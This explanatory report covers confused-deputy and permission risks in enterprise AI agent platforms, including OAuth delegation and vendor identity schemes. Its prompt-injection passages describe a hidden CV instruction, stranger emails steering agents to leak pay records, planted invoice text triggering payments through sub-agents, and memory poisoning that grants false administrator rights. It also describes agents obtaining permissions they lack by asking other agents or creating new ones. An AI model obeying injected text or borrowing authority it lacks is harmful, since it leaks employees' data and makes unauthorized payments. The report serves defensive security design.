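# Permissions and Confused-Deputy Risks in Enterprise AI Agent Platforms

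## What enterprise agent platforms are and what a confused deputy is

An enterprise agent platform is a commercial service on which a company builds, runs and manages AI agents. An agent here means a language model that plans a task and calls software tools to carry it out. It can look up a customer record, open a support ticket or send an email, while a chatbot only produces text. The systems behind those tools restrict who may do what, so every platform has to determine whose permissions an agent uses, which tools it may call and what is logged.

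A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, about a compiler that wiped out a company's billing records even though every access check worked as designed. Agents have revived the problem because they have access to business data and take direction from ordinary language, some of it written by strangers.

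Most of the large platforms come from companies that already ran their customers' servers or held their records. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets staff build agents with little or no programming, and companies also use it to customize Microsoft's ready-made Employee Self-Service agent for HR and IT questions. Google's Gemini Enterprise offers search and agents across a company's documents and applications. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore is a set of cloud services for developers who write their own agents. Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents on the customer records in its sales and service software. ServiceNow, whose software routes IT and HR requests, sells agents that handle those requests. Workday stores its customers' personnel and payroll records, and employees can ask its Self-Service Agent about them.

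These products overlap and call each other. McCann (2026), in *Workday Brings HR and Finance Tools Closer to Everyday Workflows*, reported that Workday had put its agent inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. ServiceNow's *Use HCM AI agents for HR Service Delivery Advanced Integration with Workday* describes another agent that retrieves a time-off balance. A question about vacation days can therefore reach the same record by several routes, which may not all use the same credential.

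### One request, from question to database

Suppose an employee asks an agent how much vacation she has left. Microsoft's *ESS Workday Scenarios* includes a sample tool for this, EmployeeGetVacationBalance, which returns the requesting user's balance from Workday. In Microsoft's current design, the request goes roughly as follows.

1. The employee signs in through Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, with her own login and whatever second factor her company requires. Entra issues an access token, a string of characters that stands for her for a limited time.
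2. She types the question. The platform combines it with the builder's instructions and a description of each available tool, and passes the whole text to the model. The model needs no credential for this.
3. The model answers with a structured request: the tool's name and any values the tool needs. This is still only text. In the account that Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give of a tool call, the software around the model holds the credentials and executes the call.
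4. The platform's connector sends the request to Workday with a token that identifies the employee. Microsoft's *Set up the simplified Workday integration for Employee Self-Service* specifies the signed-in user's identity for every call to Workday.
5. Workday checks whether this employee may read this record, then fetches it from the database. The database login at this last hop belongs to Workday's own software, as is normal in business applications.
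6. The balance goes back to the platform, which adds it to the model's text, and the model words a reply.

Step 5 provides the protection. Microsoft's *Securely integrating with external systems* states that Workday applies its own access rules just as if the employee had signed in there directly. If the model picks the wrong tool or fills in a colleague's ID, the request still arrives in the employee's name, so Workday can refuse it.

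An older arrangement, which Microsoft still supports, weakens that link. Microsoft's *Integrate Workday with your Employee Self-Service deployment* has an administrator create two "integration system users" in Workday, which are accounts for software rather than people. One of them runs the report that identifies the employee, and it can read work email addresses, staffing information and worker IDs. The employee sees the same answer either way, but this lookup runs under a program's account, so Workday depends on the program to request the right person's information.

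### Authentication, authorization and OAuth

This example involves two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request (step 1), and authorization determines whether that party may do what it is trying to do (step 5). The definitions go back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* also supplied the word "principal" for any entity that can receive permissions and be held accountable for their use. An agent may present a valid token and still not be authorized to make a particular call.

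Companies usually attach permissions to roles and then put people in those roles, rather than granting permissions person by person. In the Workday setup above, the "Employee as self" role can read home contact details, and both that role and "Manager" can read work contact details. Workday's own agent follows the same pattern. According to Workday's *Set Up Self-Service Agent*, administrators assign each of the agent's skills to particular groups of employees, and when someone uses the agent, Workday checks that person's access to both the agent and the functions it calls.

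A service account is an account for a program, like the two integration users. Such accounts suit work that concerns no particular employee, such as copying an organization chart overnight, and they tend to have broad access and remain in use for a long time. In Microsoft's *Create an integration system user (ISU) on Workday*, written for a different product, Workday sets the account's session timeout to zero so that the session never expires and interrupts the integration. This also helps anyone who steals the credential, who can then reach every record available to the account's role.

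The tokens come from OAuth, the standard way to let one application use another on a person's behalf. Before OAuth, people usually gave the first application their password for the second. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists problems with this: the application had to store the password, it gained far more access than it needed, and the owner could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. Under OAuth, a person can let a printing service fetch her photos from a photo site without giving it her password. She signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a token. In the leave request, the employee corresponds to the photo owner, the agent platform to the printing service, and Workday to the photo site.

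A token has a lifetime and one or more scopes, which name the kinds of access it allows. Scopes are coarse. Workday's cover whole functional areas of its software, so a scope might allow access to absence records in general, with the role check limiting the employee to her own. A scope also doesn't record why a call is made. If the employee's token allows time-off requests, it looks the same whether she wanted the time off or the model misread her.

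OAuth also lets an application act for itself, using client credentials to obtain a token in its own name with no user involved. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a later extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets a service trade the token it received for a new one that is valid for the next service down the line. A short-lived token of this kind that lets an agent call one service for one user is called an on-behalf-of token; in the standard's worked example, it lasts one minute. The new token can identify both the user and the program acting for her, which is called delegation, or only the user, which is called impersonation. Under impersonation, the next service cannot distinguish the program from the user.

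Agent platforms use all of these mechanisms, and each tool call runs under one of three arrangements. With delegated access, the agent acts with rights passed on from the user who made the request. With its own identity, the agent has a separate account and permissions, much like a service account. With the builder's credentials, the person who made the agent connects it to a system using their own login, and everyone who runs the agent then uses that login, usually without knowing it.

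Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the classic source for the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its job requires. The principle is hard to apply to an agent that takes requests in plain language because, unlike a payroll program, the agent has no single job whose required permissions someone can list. Its tasks depend on what users ask, so its builder is tempted to grant enough permissions for everything they might request.

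### Hardy's compiler

The problem got its name from a 1970s case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy calls it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into code the machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Staff had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on the use of language features and write them to a file in SYSX. Ordinary users could not write to that directory, so staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file there.

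The billing file was also in SYSX. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. Because the compiler had its license, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

The checks all passed because they concerned only the compiler. The user was allowed to run it and choose an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The operating system never checked whether the user had permission to access the billing file, which the user had named as the output. It would have refused if the user had tried to open that file directly.

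Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject output files in other directories, but people had good reasons to put them there. It could reject output to SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to files there. It could reject the billing file by name, but someone would then have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct when written and became wrong when someone granted the license. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

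He explains that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It was supposed to use the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority applied to which file. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program declare whose authority it was using for a given request. This fixed the compiler, but other programs soon needed to choose among more than two authorities, and the method did not extend in any obvious way to permissions unrelated to files.

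Security researchers call the underlying condition ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system grants permission based on the program's identity, no matter who supplied the name. Most operating systems today work this way, as does a tool that accepts an employee's ID from a model and looks it up with a service account.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an "unforgeable ticket" that both names an object and proves its holder may use it. With capabilities, the compiler holds one ticket for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it, and so cannot direct the compiler to it. The compiler does not need to check anything, because it uses each ticket for the purpose it came with. Hardy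 adds that his capability-based systems usually turned out smaller than conventional ones. That comparison deserves a little caution because he was senior architect at a company with its own capability-based operating system, but his argument about the compiler does not depend on it.

In an example of a confused deputy from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show her everyone's salary. She has no access to the HR database, but the agent has access for administrative tasks and runs the query. Nobody has hacked anything, and the employee may not know that she asked for restricted data. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a system that addresses this problem with capabilities, which the paper acknowledges are an old mechanism. An agent starts with a grant tied to the user's task and can pass part of that grant to another agent but never add to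 it.

### Prompt injection

In Hardy's example, the user had to type the file name himself, but an agent can be misled by input from someone who has no account anywhere in the company.

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web form, that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that sentence as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

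SQL injection, an older attack on databases, works much like this. A visitor types something into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how the builder's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email all enter the model in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the same layers process. The model only predicts the next token from everything before it.

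Developers label the user's turn and the output of tools, and they train models to give some labels priority over others. This helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that such labels are not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a reason in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built probes to measure which speaker a model internally assigns to a passage, and found that the assignment follows how the text sounds rather than how the developer labeled it. So the model internally represents a sentence on a web page as a user's request if it sounds like one. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model produced any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

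*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models of the current design. These models cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, untrusted text enters the same computation that controls their behavior, and no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways to phrase the same instruction. The proof rules out a guarantee, but attacks now often fail. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of the attacks in 129 browser test scenarios succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September 2026 models, notes further improvement.

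A two percent attack success rate is low for a chatbot but more worrying for an agent that reads a company's incoming mail all day, because the attacker can keep sending emails. The damage from a successful attack depends on the agent's permissions. David C advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and to assume that whoever controls the text might be able to use any tool the agent can call. Delegated access, in which the agent works with the employee's own token, stops her from using the agent to see her colleagues' salaries. But a stranger's email can still steer the agent, giving the stranger access to everything she is allowed to read or send.

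David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that opens mail from the public would then keep only the tools its owner would give any member of the public. This would be safe, but it would limit an assistant whose job is to act on the mail.

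## How researchers define the failure and what each permission model can prevent

Hardy's story is enough to recognize a confused deputy. To work out which arrangements of permissions prevent one, researchers have defined the failure formally. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, starts from privileges. Each is a pair (o, r), meaning an operation o on a resource r, such as reading a particular pay record. Priv(X) stands for all the privileges that X holds. A confused deputy occurs when a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) meet four conditions:

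1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U). The user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D). The deputy has it.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of that request, D performs o on r.

A company can check the first two conditions against its permission tables. The fourth is about cause, which ordinary access checks do not examine. If Hardy's compiler had overwritten the billing file because of a bug unrelated to the file name the user typed, the first three conditions would still hold, but the compiler would be a faulty program rather than a confused deputy.

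*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, which gave the example of the employee who asks for everyone's salary, defines the failure using a graph called R. Users, files, databases and the agent are points in the graph, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may access or influence the second. A confused deputy occurs when the agent reaches a target for a user who has no arrow to it: (user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R. This definition is close to Gallo's but differs in two ways. The arrows don't specify an operation, so the graph cannot show that an employee may read her record but not edit it. The definition also requires the user to have signed in and started the task, which excludes cases where a stranger's email steers the agent.

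Taken literally, both definitions include harmless requests. For example, a shopper has no right to operate a bank's transfer system, but a payment gateway does, and it moves money at the shopper's request. This meets all four of Gallo's conditions, yet nothing has gone wrong. Gallo therefore adds a set called C₀, which contains whatever the requester is entitled to *cause* through the request, including things the requester could not do directly. The shopper's C₀ includes the payment, but no user's C₀ included overwriting Tymshare's billing file. This refinement is necessary for enterprise agents because people use them partly to get things done in systems they cannot operate themselves. However, someone has to decide what each employee may cause, since an ordinary permission table lists only what she may do directly.

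A later paper, Gallo's *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), changes the first condition to (o, r) ∉ C₀. Suppose Bob may read and edit a file, and he asks an agent only to read it, but the agent uses its own rights to edit it. Under the earlier definition, this is not a confused deputy, because Bob could have edited the file himself, but under Gallo's it is, because his request did not include editing. Gallo's definition seems to fit agents better, since their users nearly always hold more rights than a single request needs. However, the paper leaves open how to derive C₀ from a request in ordinary English.

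In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further still and count any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's task as privilege escalation. They acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown in advance. The standard is attractive for judging an agent afterwards, but software cannot enforce it without first inferring what the user meant.

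### Users who gain rights and outsiders who borrow them

Two quite different situations go by the name "confused deputy".

In one form of the failure, a user gains rights through the agent that she doesn't have herself. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's developers and runs on company credentials. A developer with no access to a code repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents. An attacker who takes over that developer's account can do the same, and so gains access to everything the agent can reach.

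*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a less obvious version of the failure. A chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a shared chat channel. The agent works with her permissions, so it can read salary data, and everyone in the channel can read its answers. Colleagues can therefore learn things they could not look up themselves, even though the agent never exceeds her permissions. A safe agent would use only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares, but no standard method for that exists.

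In the other situation, an outsider's text causes an agent to act with a legitimate user's rights, as when a stranger's email steers an employee's agent. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorization as well as a weakness of the model.

Researchers disagree about what to call the case in which an outsider misuses an agent's permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses "confused deputy" only for this case, which it describes as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* calls it indirect prompt injection, and applies that label only when the instruction came from a source that had not signed in and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. By this definition, a cooking agent that follows a recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F is not under attack, because the action serves the user's task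 even though the website had not signed in.

Much of this dispute is about terminology. If the stranger takes the place of U in Gallo's original definition, the email case meets all four conditions: the stranger cannot read the employee's files, the agent can, the email amounts to a request, and the agent acts on it. The difference still matters in practice because a control that fully prevents the failure when the user makes the request may do nothing when an outsider makes it.

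### Five hundred pay records

Suppose an HR agent can read 500 pay records and send email. An employee who uses it can read only her own record and can also send email. The agent reads her incoming mail, including messages from strangers. The number of records that can leak depends on the rule for which actions are allowed.

| Rule | Records the employee can obtain | Records a stranger's email can cause the agent to send out |
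|---|---|---|
| Agent's own identity | 500 | 500 |
| Intersection rule | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone who influenced the action must have permission | 1, if the agent has not yet read the stranger's email | 0 |

**Agent's own identity.** The agent's account may read every record, so the HR system grants its requests, and the employee can get a colleague's salary by asking the agent for it. Using the builder's credentials has the same result if the builder can read all 500 records. Gallo proves more generally that a system cannot be safe from confused deputies if the agent holds rights that the requester lacks and the access check ignores which request led to a call. If the check depends only on the agent's rights, it must give the same answer whether the payroll manager or the employee prompted the call.

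**Intersection rule.** An action goes ahead only if both the user and the agent have permission for it:

allowed actions = Priv(user) ∩ Priv(agent)

In this case, the intersection rule lets the agent only read one record and send email, so a request for a colleague's salary fails whatever the model outputs. Plain delegated access would give the same result here, since the employee's token opens only her own record. The two models give different results when the user has broad rights. If the payroll manager runs an agent meant only for booking leave, delegated access can give the agent all 500 records, while the intersection rule gives it none, because the agent has no permission to read pay.

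The stranger's email can still get the agent to look up the employee's record and send it to an outside address. The employee and the agent are both allowed to read her record and send email, so both steps pass the permission checks. Each agent that follows the instruction now leaks one record instead of 500, but the stranger can email all 500 employees.

**Permission for everyone who influenced the action.** *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a stricter intersection. The system records who wrote each piece of text the model has read and allows an action only if all of those people are permitted to perform it. The stranger is not permitted to read the pay record or send mail from the employee's account, so once the agent has read the stranger's email, the system refuses both actions without having to judge whether the email was malicious.

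That is also the rule's weakness, because harmless influences count too. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status taken from Ben's report, and the update goes through only if Ben also has permission to make it. By the same logic, an agent that has read a supplier's invoice could not enter it in the accounts, because no supplier may write to them. The order of steps helps a little, because an agent that acts for Ava before it opens Ben's report needs only her permission. The paper proves that the rule is safe under stated conditions but makes no claim about how much useful work agents can still do under it.

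The rule also doesn't stop people from misusing rights they already have. If the instruction came from a payroll clerk who may read and email every record, the system would not block the clerk's influence.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that keeps a history of the session and refuses combinations of actions that the company has prohibited. For example, reading a confidential document and sending an external email may each be permitted, but together they move the document out of the company. The employee could look up her pay, but the agent would then send nothing outside for the rest of that session, not even a note to her accountant. The system does not block combinations that nobody thought to prohibit.

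### Why tool gating does not settle whether a call is allowed

Tool gating, the simplest of these controls, limits which tools an agent can call. It could protect the pay record by removing the email tool. It cannot help when the agent needs both the pay record and the email tool, because a message to the payroll office and a message to a stranger are calls to the same tool and differ only in the address.

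*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) contrasts this with per-call authorization, which checks the actual values in each call before it runs. The paper's example is a payment agent that may update the account where a merchant receives money. Software around the model usually checks that the values have the right form, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. Only a comparison with a list of verified accounts can distinguish it from the merchant's real one. Without that comparison, the system relies on the model for both the action and the evidence that the action is permitted.

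Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five questions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which values that tool may receive, how much data returns to the model, and what a sub-agent inherits. Tool gating controls only which tools the agent can see.

Per-call authorization also has a gap if it treats each call separately, which is why Muruaga uses session history. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* describes a finer test, called data isolation, that checks where each piece of information in a call came from and whether it may go to the recipient. Under this test, the agent could email a stranger about a meeting but could not include the pay record. Of these rules, this is probably the closest to what a company wants, but it is hard to build because no one can reliably tell which parts of a language model's output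 come from a given record.

### Why the policy has to sit outside the model

A check offers little protection if an attacker can influence the policy it enforces. For example, an agent might keep its own list of approved email recipients, adding people as it learns whom the employee writes to. The same text that makes the agent email a stranger could also make it add the stranger to the list. Mellafe Zuvic calls this kind of design circular.

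A less obvious form of the confused-deputy failure involves an agent's memory. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* describes an agent with a memory that lasts between sessions. A planted document states that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights, and the agent stores this as a fact. When Alice later asks for data, the agent consults its memory and treats her as an administrator, though the real permission table has not changed.

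An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", has the same defect. The model usually follows it, but nothing blocks the tool call if it does not. Muruaga therefore does not treat such an instruction as equivalent to an approval step in software that the model cannot alter.

Mellafe Zuvic draws the strictest conclusion, that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even if it is drafted long before the agent runs. Most companies may be unable to follow this rule, now that staff use models to write so much of their configuration. Having a person carefully review each drafted rule would presumably remove most of the danger, but the paper makes no exception for that.

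Better models make fewer bad calls, but Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that they cannot replace a check outside the model. A model may read exactly the same words in two sessions, one where a manager with the necessary rights wrote them and one where an attacker did. A defense that uses only the text and the user's request must decide both cases alike, so it either permits the attack or refuses the manager. To tell the cases apart, the system has to keep a record, outside the model, of who wrote the text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that when two actions are both permitted, permissions alone cannot show which one the user wanted, so the choice still needs the model or a clearer request.

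### From the person to the tool

So far the example has had one user and one agent. In larger systems, a request passes through several parties that each have permissions of their own. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers:

- the human who makes the request
- the operator, which is the company that configures the agent, chooses its tools and supplies its credentials
- the main agent, which plans the task
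- sub-agents, which carry out parts of it
- the tools, such as databases, mailboxes and payment services

Authority should start with the human, stay within the operator's rules and narrow at each step down. A sub-agent asked to summarize a document needs to read that document and nothing else. In practice authority can widen, a failure that the paper calls authority drift. It gives this example:

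1. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. This requires only reading.
2. One message contains text that asks for a payment.
3. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent and does not mention that the task was read-only.
4. The sub-agent, which has payment rights for other work, calls the payment service with a valid credential.
5. The payment service confirms the credential and pays. It has no means of knowing that the user asked for a summary.

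The agent needs permission to read the inbox, but the inbox also contains text from strangers. The paper therefore recommends separately tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from, and checking both before a call runs.

The handover in step 3 can fail even when no outsider is involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission asking another agent that has it to do the task. The second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. Models are prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of a prompt's sender. In some systems, an agent can also create a new agent that has the missing permission and give it the task.

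To prevent drift, the system can apply the intersection rule again at every handover. In Muruaga's design, a sub-agent gets only the rights that both its parent's current scope and its own role allow, while prohibited combinations accumulate along the chain. Software outside the model does the calculation. Gallo writes the requirement as Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, meaning that the rights at each step are a subset of those at the step before, so a right missing at the start can never appear later. In the invoice case, the chain starts with permission to read, so the finance sub-agent cannot use its payment rights for this request. If the user's request had carried the right to pay, the same rule would have let the planted text trigger a payment.

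OAuth token exchange helps only in part because, as Muruaga notes, recording who acted for the user does not limit what that actor may do. An agent's rights can also widen without any handover. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a company approved to read calendars and that gained access to email and payments when someone later added tools. The approval no longer matches what the agent can do, even though its code is the same.

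### What these models assume

Each proof is sound under its assumptions, but a real product may not meet them. Gallo assumes that every action passes through the check and that the system can trace every action to the request that caused it. Tracing is difficult because a request might leave a note in a database that a scheduled job reads an hour later and acts on under its own authority. The system would then treat the job as having started on its own, even though the request caused the action. Hardy's compiler can escape the check in the same way if the system treats its write to the billing file as routine housekeeping. Gallo acknowledges this limit. The theorem therefore excludes the original confused deputy only if something else has already identified whose request caused the write.

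Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's approach requires an accurate record of who wrote everything the model read. Documents with several authors, text pasted from elsewhere and unsigned web pages would make that record hard to keep. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* relies on ideal functions that identify which text caused an action and whether the action served the user's goal. The paper presents these functions as specifications that real systems can only approximate. Its framework covers only one agent working for one user, so it does not describe how authority should pass between agents.

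None of this establishes which rule a commercial platform applies. A vendor might use the intersection rule for its own HR connector and the builder's credentials for another connector, and a proof about the first would not apply to the second.

The rules also assume a company's permission tables are correct. If someone once gave the employee access to all 500 pay records and forgot to remove it, the intersection rule and every check along the chain still allow access to all 500. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave that problem to an audit of the permissions, because testing the model or analyzing the rule would not reveal it.

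## Whose permissions an agent uses on each platform

The proofs above show what can leak under a known rule. In a commercial product, the rule often depends on which option someone chose when setting up the agent. Most platforms let an agent act under one of at least two identities, and an agent with several tools may use a different identity for each tool.

Vendors' documentation is the best public source on these options. It shows how a vendor designed its product but not how customers configure it, and two companies on the same platform can have opposite rules. The documentation does give the defaults, which probably determine whose permissions an agent uses for customers who never review the settings.

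### The builder's login in Copilot Studio

Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent a "maker". When a maker adds a tool that needs a login, such as a connector to another company's software or a workflow in Power Automate, Microsoft's automation service, the maker chooses whose credentials the tool uses. With end-user credentials, each user signs in to the connected service, and the tool runs under that user's account. With maker-provided credentials, the tool runs under the maker's account. Microsoft enables both options by default.

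In the example of the 500 pay records, a payroll manager might build an agent that tells staff when they will be paid, and connect it to the payroll system with her own login. Her login opens all 500 records, so the agent may be able to read any of them for any employee who asks. An agent account with the same rights would allow the same access, but someone would have chosen those rights for an agent. The manager's rights are based on her own job and change when it does. Microsoft warns that users might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits.

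Platforms let agents use their maker's login because it is convenient. An employee with no account in the warehouse system can still ask an agent whether an item is in stock. Nobody has to sign in twice, and the agent can run at night. If the tool can only read data, and the agent's users are allowed to see everything in the connected system, sharing the login reveals nothing they shouldn't see. But a personal login usually gives access to far more than the one table the maker meant to share.

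Administrators can now block agents from using the maker's login. Microsoft announced that this control would arrive on October 30, 2025, and later gave August 25, 2026 as the date of general availability, according to customer notices republished by the IT company itelio. The block is off by default, and administrators can turn it on for one environment (a container for a company's agents and their data) or for a group of environments.

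The block applies immediately to existing and new agents. Every tool in the environment switches to end-user credentials, and people who start a new conversation have to sign in to the connected service. The block also covers Power Automate workflows and stored API keys, so a maker cannot get around it by putting her login in a workflow. As Microsoft intends, an employee without an account in the connected system gets nothing from that system.

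Blocking the maker's login also stops agents that work in the background. Without that login, each tool call needs a live user to sign in, and an agent that starts on a schedule has no such user. Microsoft warns that these agents will fail for lack of credentials. A company that wants the block but also runs unattended agents therefore has to keep them in a separate environment or give them an identity that needs no live sign-in.

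Microsoft has also announced a narrower measure, according to another notice on itelio's site. It is a check that stops makers from sharing agents and workflows that rely on unsafe identities, such as a maker's login not intended for reuse. Its public preview was due on July 24, 2026. This seems to fit the actual problem better, because a maker's login gives other people new rights only when she shares the agent. Even before then, a stranger could still misuse the login through an email.

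### Microsoft's accounts for agents

Microsoft also gives agents their own accounts, through a product called Entra Agent ID. The product extends the identity service employees already use to sign in. It became generally available on May 1, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026).

Entra Agent ID separates an agent's credentials from its permissions. A blueprint is a template for a family of agents, and it holds the credentials they use to prove who they are. Each agent made from the blueprint has an agent identity, which holds that agent's permissions, so a company can give different permissions to two agents made from the same blueprint. However, Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) points out that anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to affect every agent made from it.

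An agent identity can also have a user account attached, for an agent that has to look like an employee. The main reason to create one is that some systems accept only users. In the preview that Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes, the account can have a mailbox, file storage and a place in the organization chart, and colleagues can mention it by name in a chat. It cannot have a password, so Microsoft exempts it from multifactor authentication. It belongs permanently to one agent, and Microsoft deletes it along with that agent. In another preview, Microsoft requires such an account for Copilot Studio agents that need data from Dataverse, its business database.

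Microsoft lists three ways for an agent to obtain a token:

- **On-behalf-of flow.** An employee signs in to an application, which passes her token to the agent. As Microsoft's *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* explains, the blueprint first uses its credentials to get an exchange token. The agent identity then trades that token and the employee's token for a new one that the next service will accept. The new token names the employee as its subject and the agent as the actor.
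- **Autonomous app flow.** No user takes part. The agent identity gets a token in its own name and uses permissions that an administrator has granted to it.
- **Agent's user account flow.** The blueprint obtains a token for the agent identity, which uses it to obtain a token for the attached user account. Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* allows only one agent identity to use a given account.

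In the last of these, the agent acts through its own user account, so no employee's permissions limit it. Its token is a user token, and Microsoft describes the agent as working "with user context", which is easy to misread as an employee's context. This report classes the account as the agent's own identity, in a form that mailboxes and chat systems accept.

The on-behalf-of flow is delegated access, which requires consent. An employee can consent for herself, or an administrator can consent once for the whole company, after which nobody else sees a prompt. Agents can also automatically inherit permissions from their blueprint. An agent may therefore act "on behalf of" an employee who signed in but never agreed to this use of her access.

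The scopes that the employee or the administrator approved limit the token. This brings the flow close to the intersection rule, since a call needs both an approved scope and the employee's own right to the data. But a scope for reading mail usually covers her whole mailbox, even when the agent needs only a small part of it.

Rules aimed at an agent may also not apply when it works for a user. Conditional Access is Microsoft's system for allowing or blocking access based on conditions such as location or risk. Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, recorded a clarification that Conditional Access policies targeting agent identities do not apply to on-behalf-of traffic, because the user is the subject of that traffic. An administrator who blocks a suspicious agent with such a policy would still have to separately stop it from acting for employees.

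Many existing agents lack these identities. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, new agents receive one automatically if the company has enabled the feature, while existing agents keep an older kind of application account. Existing agents cannot be converted directly. Microsoft's *Migrate Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID* instructs companies to recreate agents built before March 18, 2026, or before the company opted in. Even with a new identity, a separate setting determines whether a tool uses the maker's or the end user's credentials.

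### Google's separate identities

Google Cloud distinguishes the user's identity, the agent's identity and a delegated identity, which combines the two when the agent acts for that user. The scheme covers Gemini Enterprise and agents that developers host on Google's cloud.

The agent's identity is an account tied to the resource that runs the agent. Google issues it a cryptographic certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews it automatically. Access tokens for Google's own services work only with that certificate, so a thief who copies a token cannot use it from another machine. Google contrasts agent identities with ordinary service accounts. Several programs often share one service account, other accounts can impersonate it, and developers can create keys for it that last for years. By default, agents do not share an identity, and Google permits neither impersonation nor long-lived keys.

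These authentication improvements make it harder to pose as the agent, but a genuine agent can still use its broad permissions for someone who lacks them.

Delegated identity addresses that problem. When a user asks an agent about her tasks in Jira, a program for tracking work, Google's auth manager opens a dialog where she signs in and consents. It then stores her token. To use the token, the agent must prove its own identity to the auth manager, and Jira receives a credential that represents the user.

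The choice between the two depends partly on what the other system accepts. Google's documentation also covers outside services that accept only an API key or a plaintext password, although Google advises against using the password. An API key normally identifies one account, regardless of which user makes the request. A company can therefore pass the user's identity through its own systems but lose it when the agent connects to the outside service.

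An administrator can use a policy called a Principal Access Boundary to list the only resources an agent's identity may reach, regardless of its other permissions. This helps if someone grants the agent too much access, but the limit is the same for every user.

When a company deletes an agent on Google's platform, the agent's permission grants stay in the policies as inactive entries until the company removes them. A replacement agent gets a new identity even if its name and code are identical, so it starts without the old permissions. This is safer than inheriting them, but whoever redeploys the agent has to grant the permissions again and could easily grant more than before.

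### Amazon's argument for exchanging tokens

On Amazon's AgentCore, the developer chooses how the agent gets access to each system it uses. *Supported authentication patterns*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes three options. The user can consent to each service separately, or the agent can log in as itself. The newest option is an on-behalf-of token exchange. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced its general availability on April 30, 2026. Before that, developers whose agents acted for users had to manage a separate consent step for each protected system.

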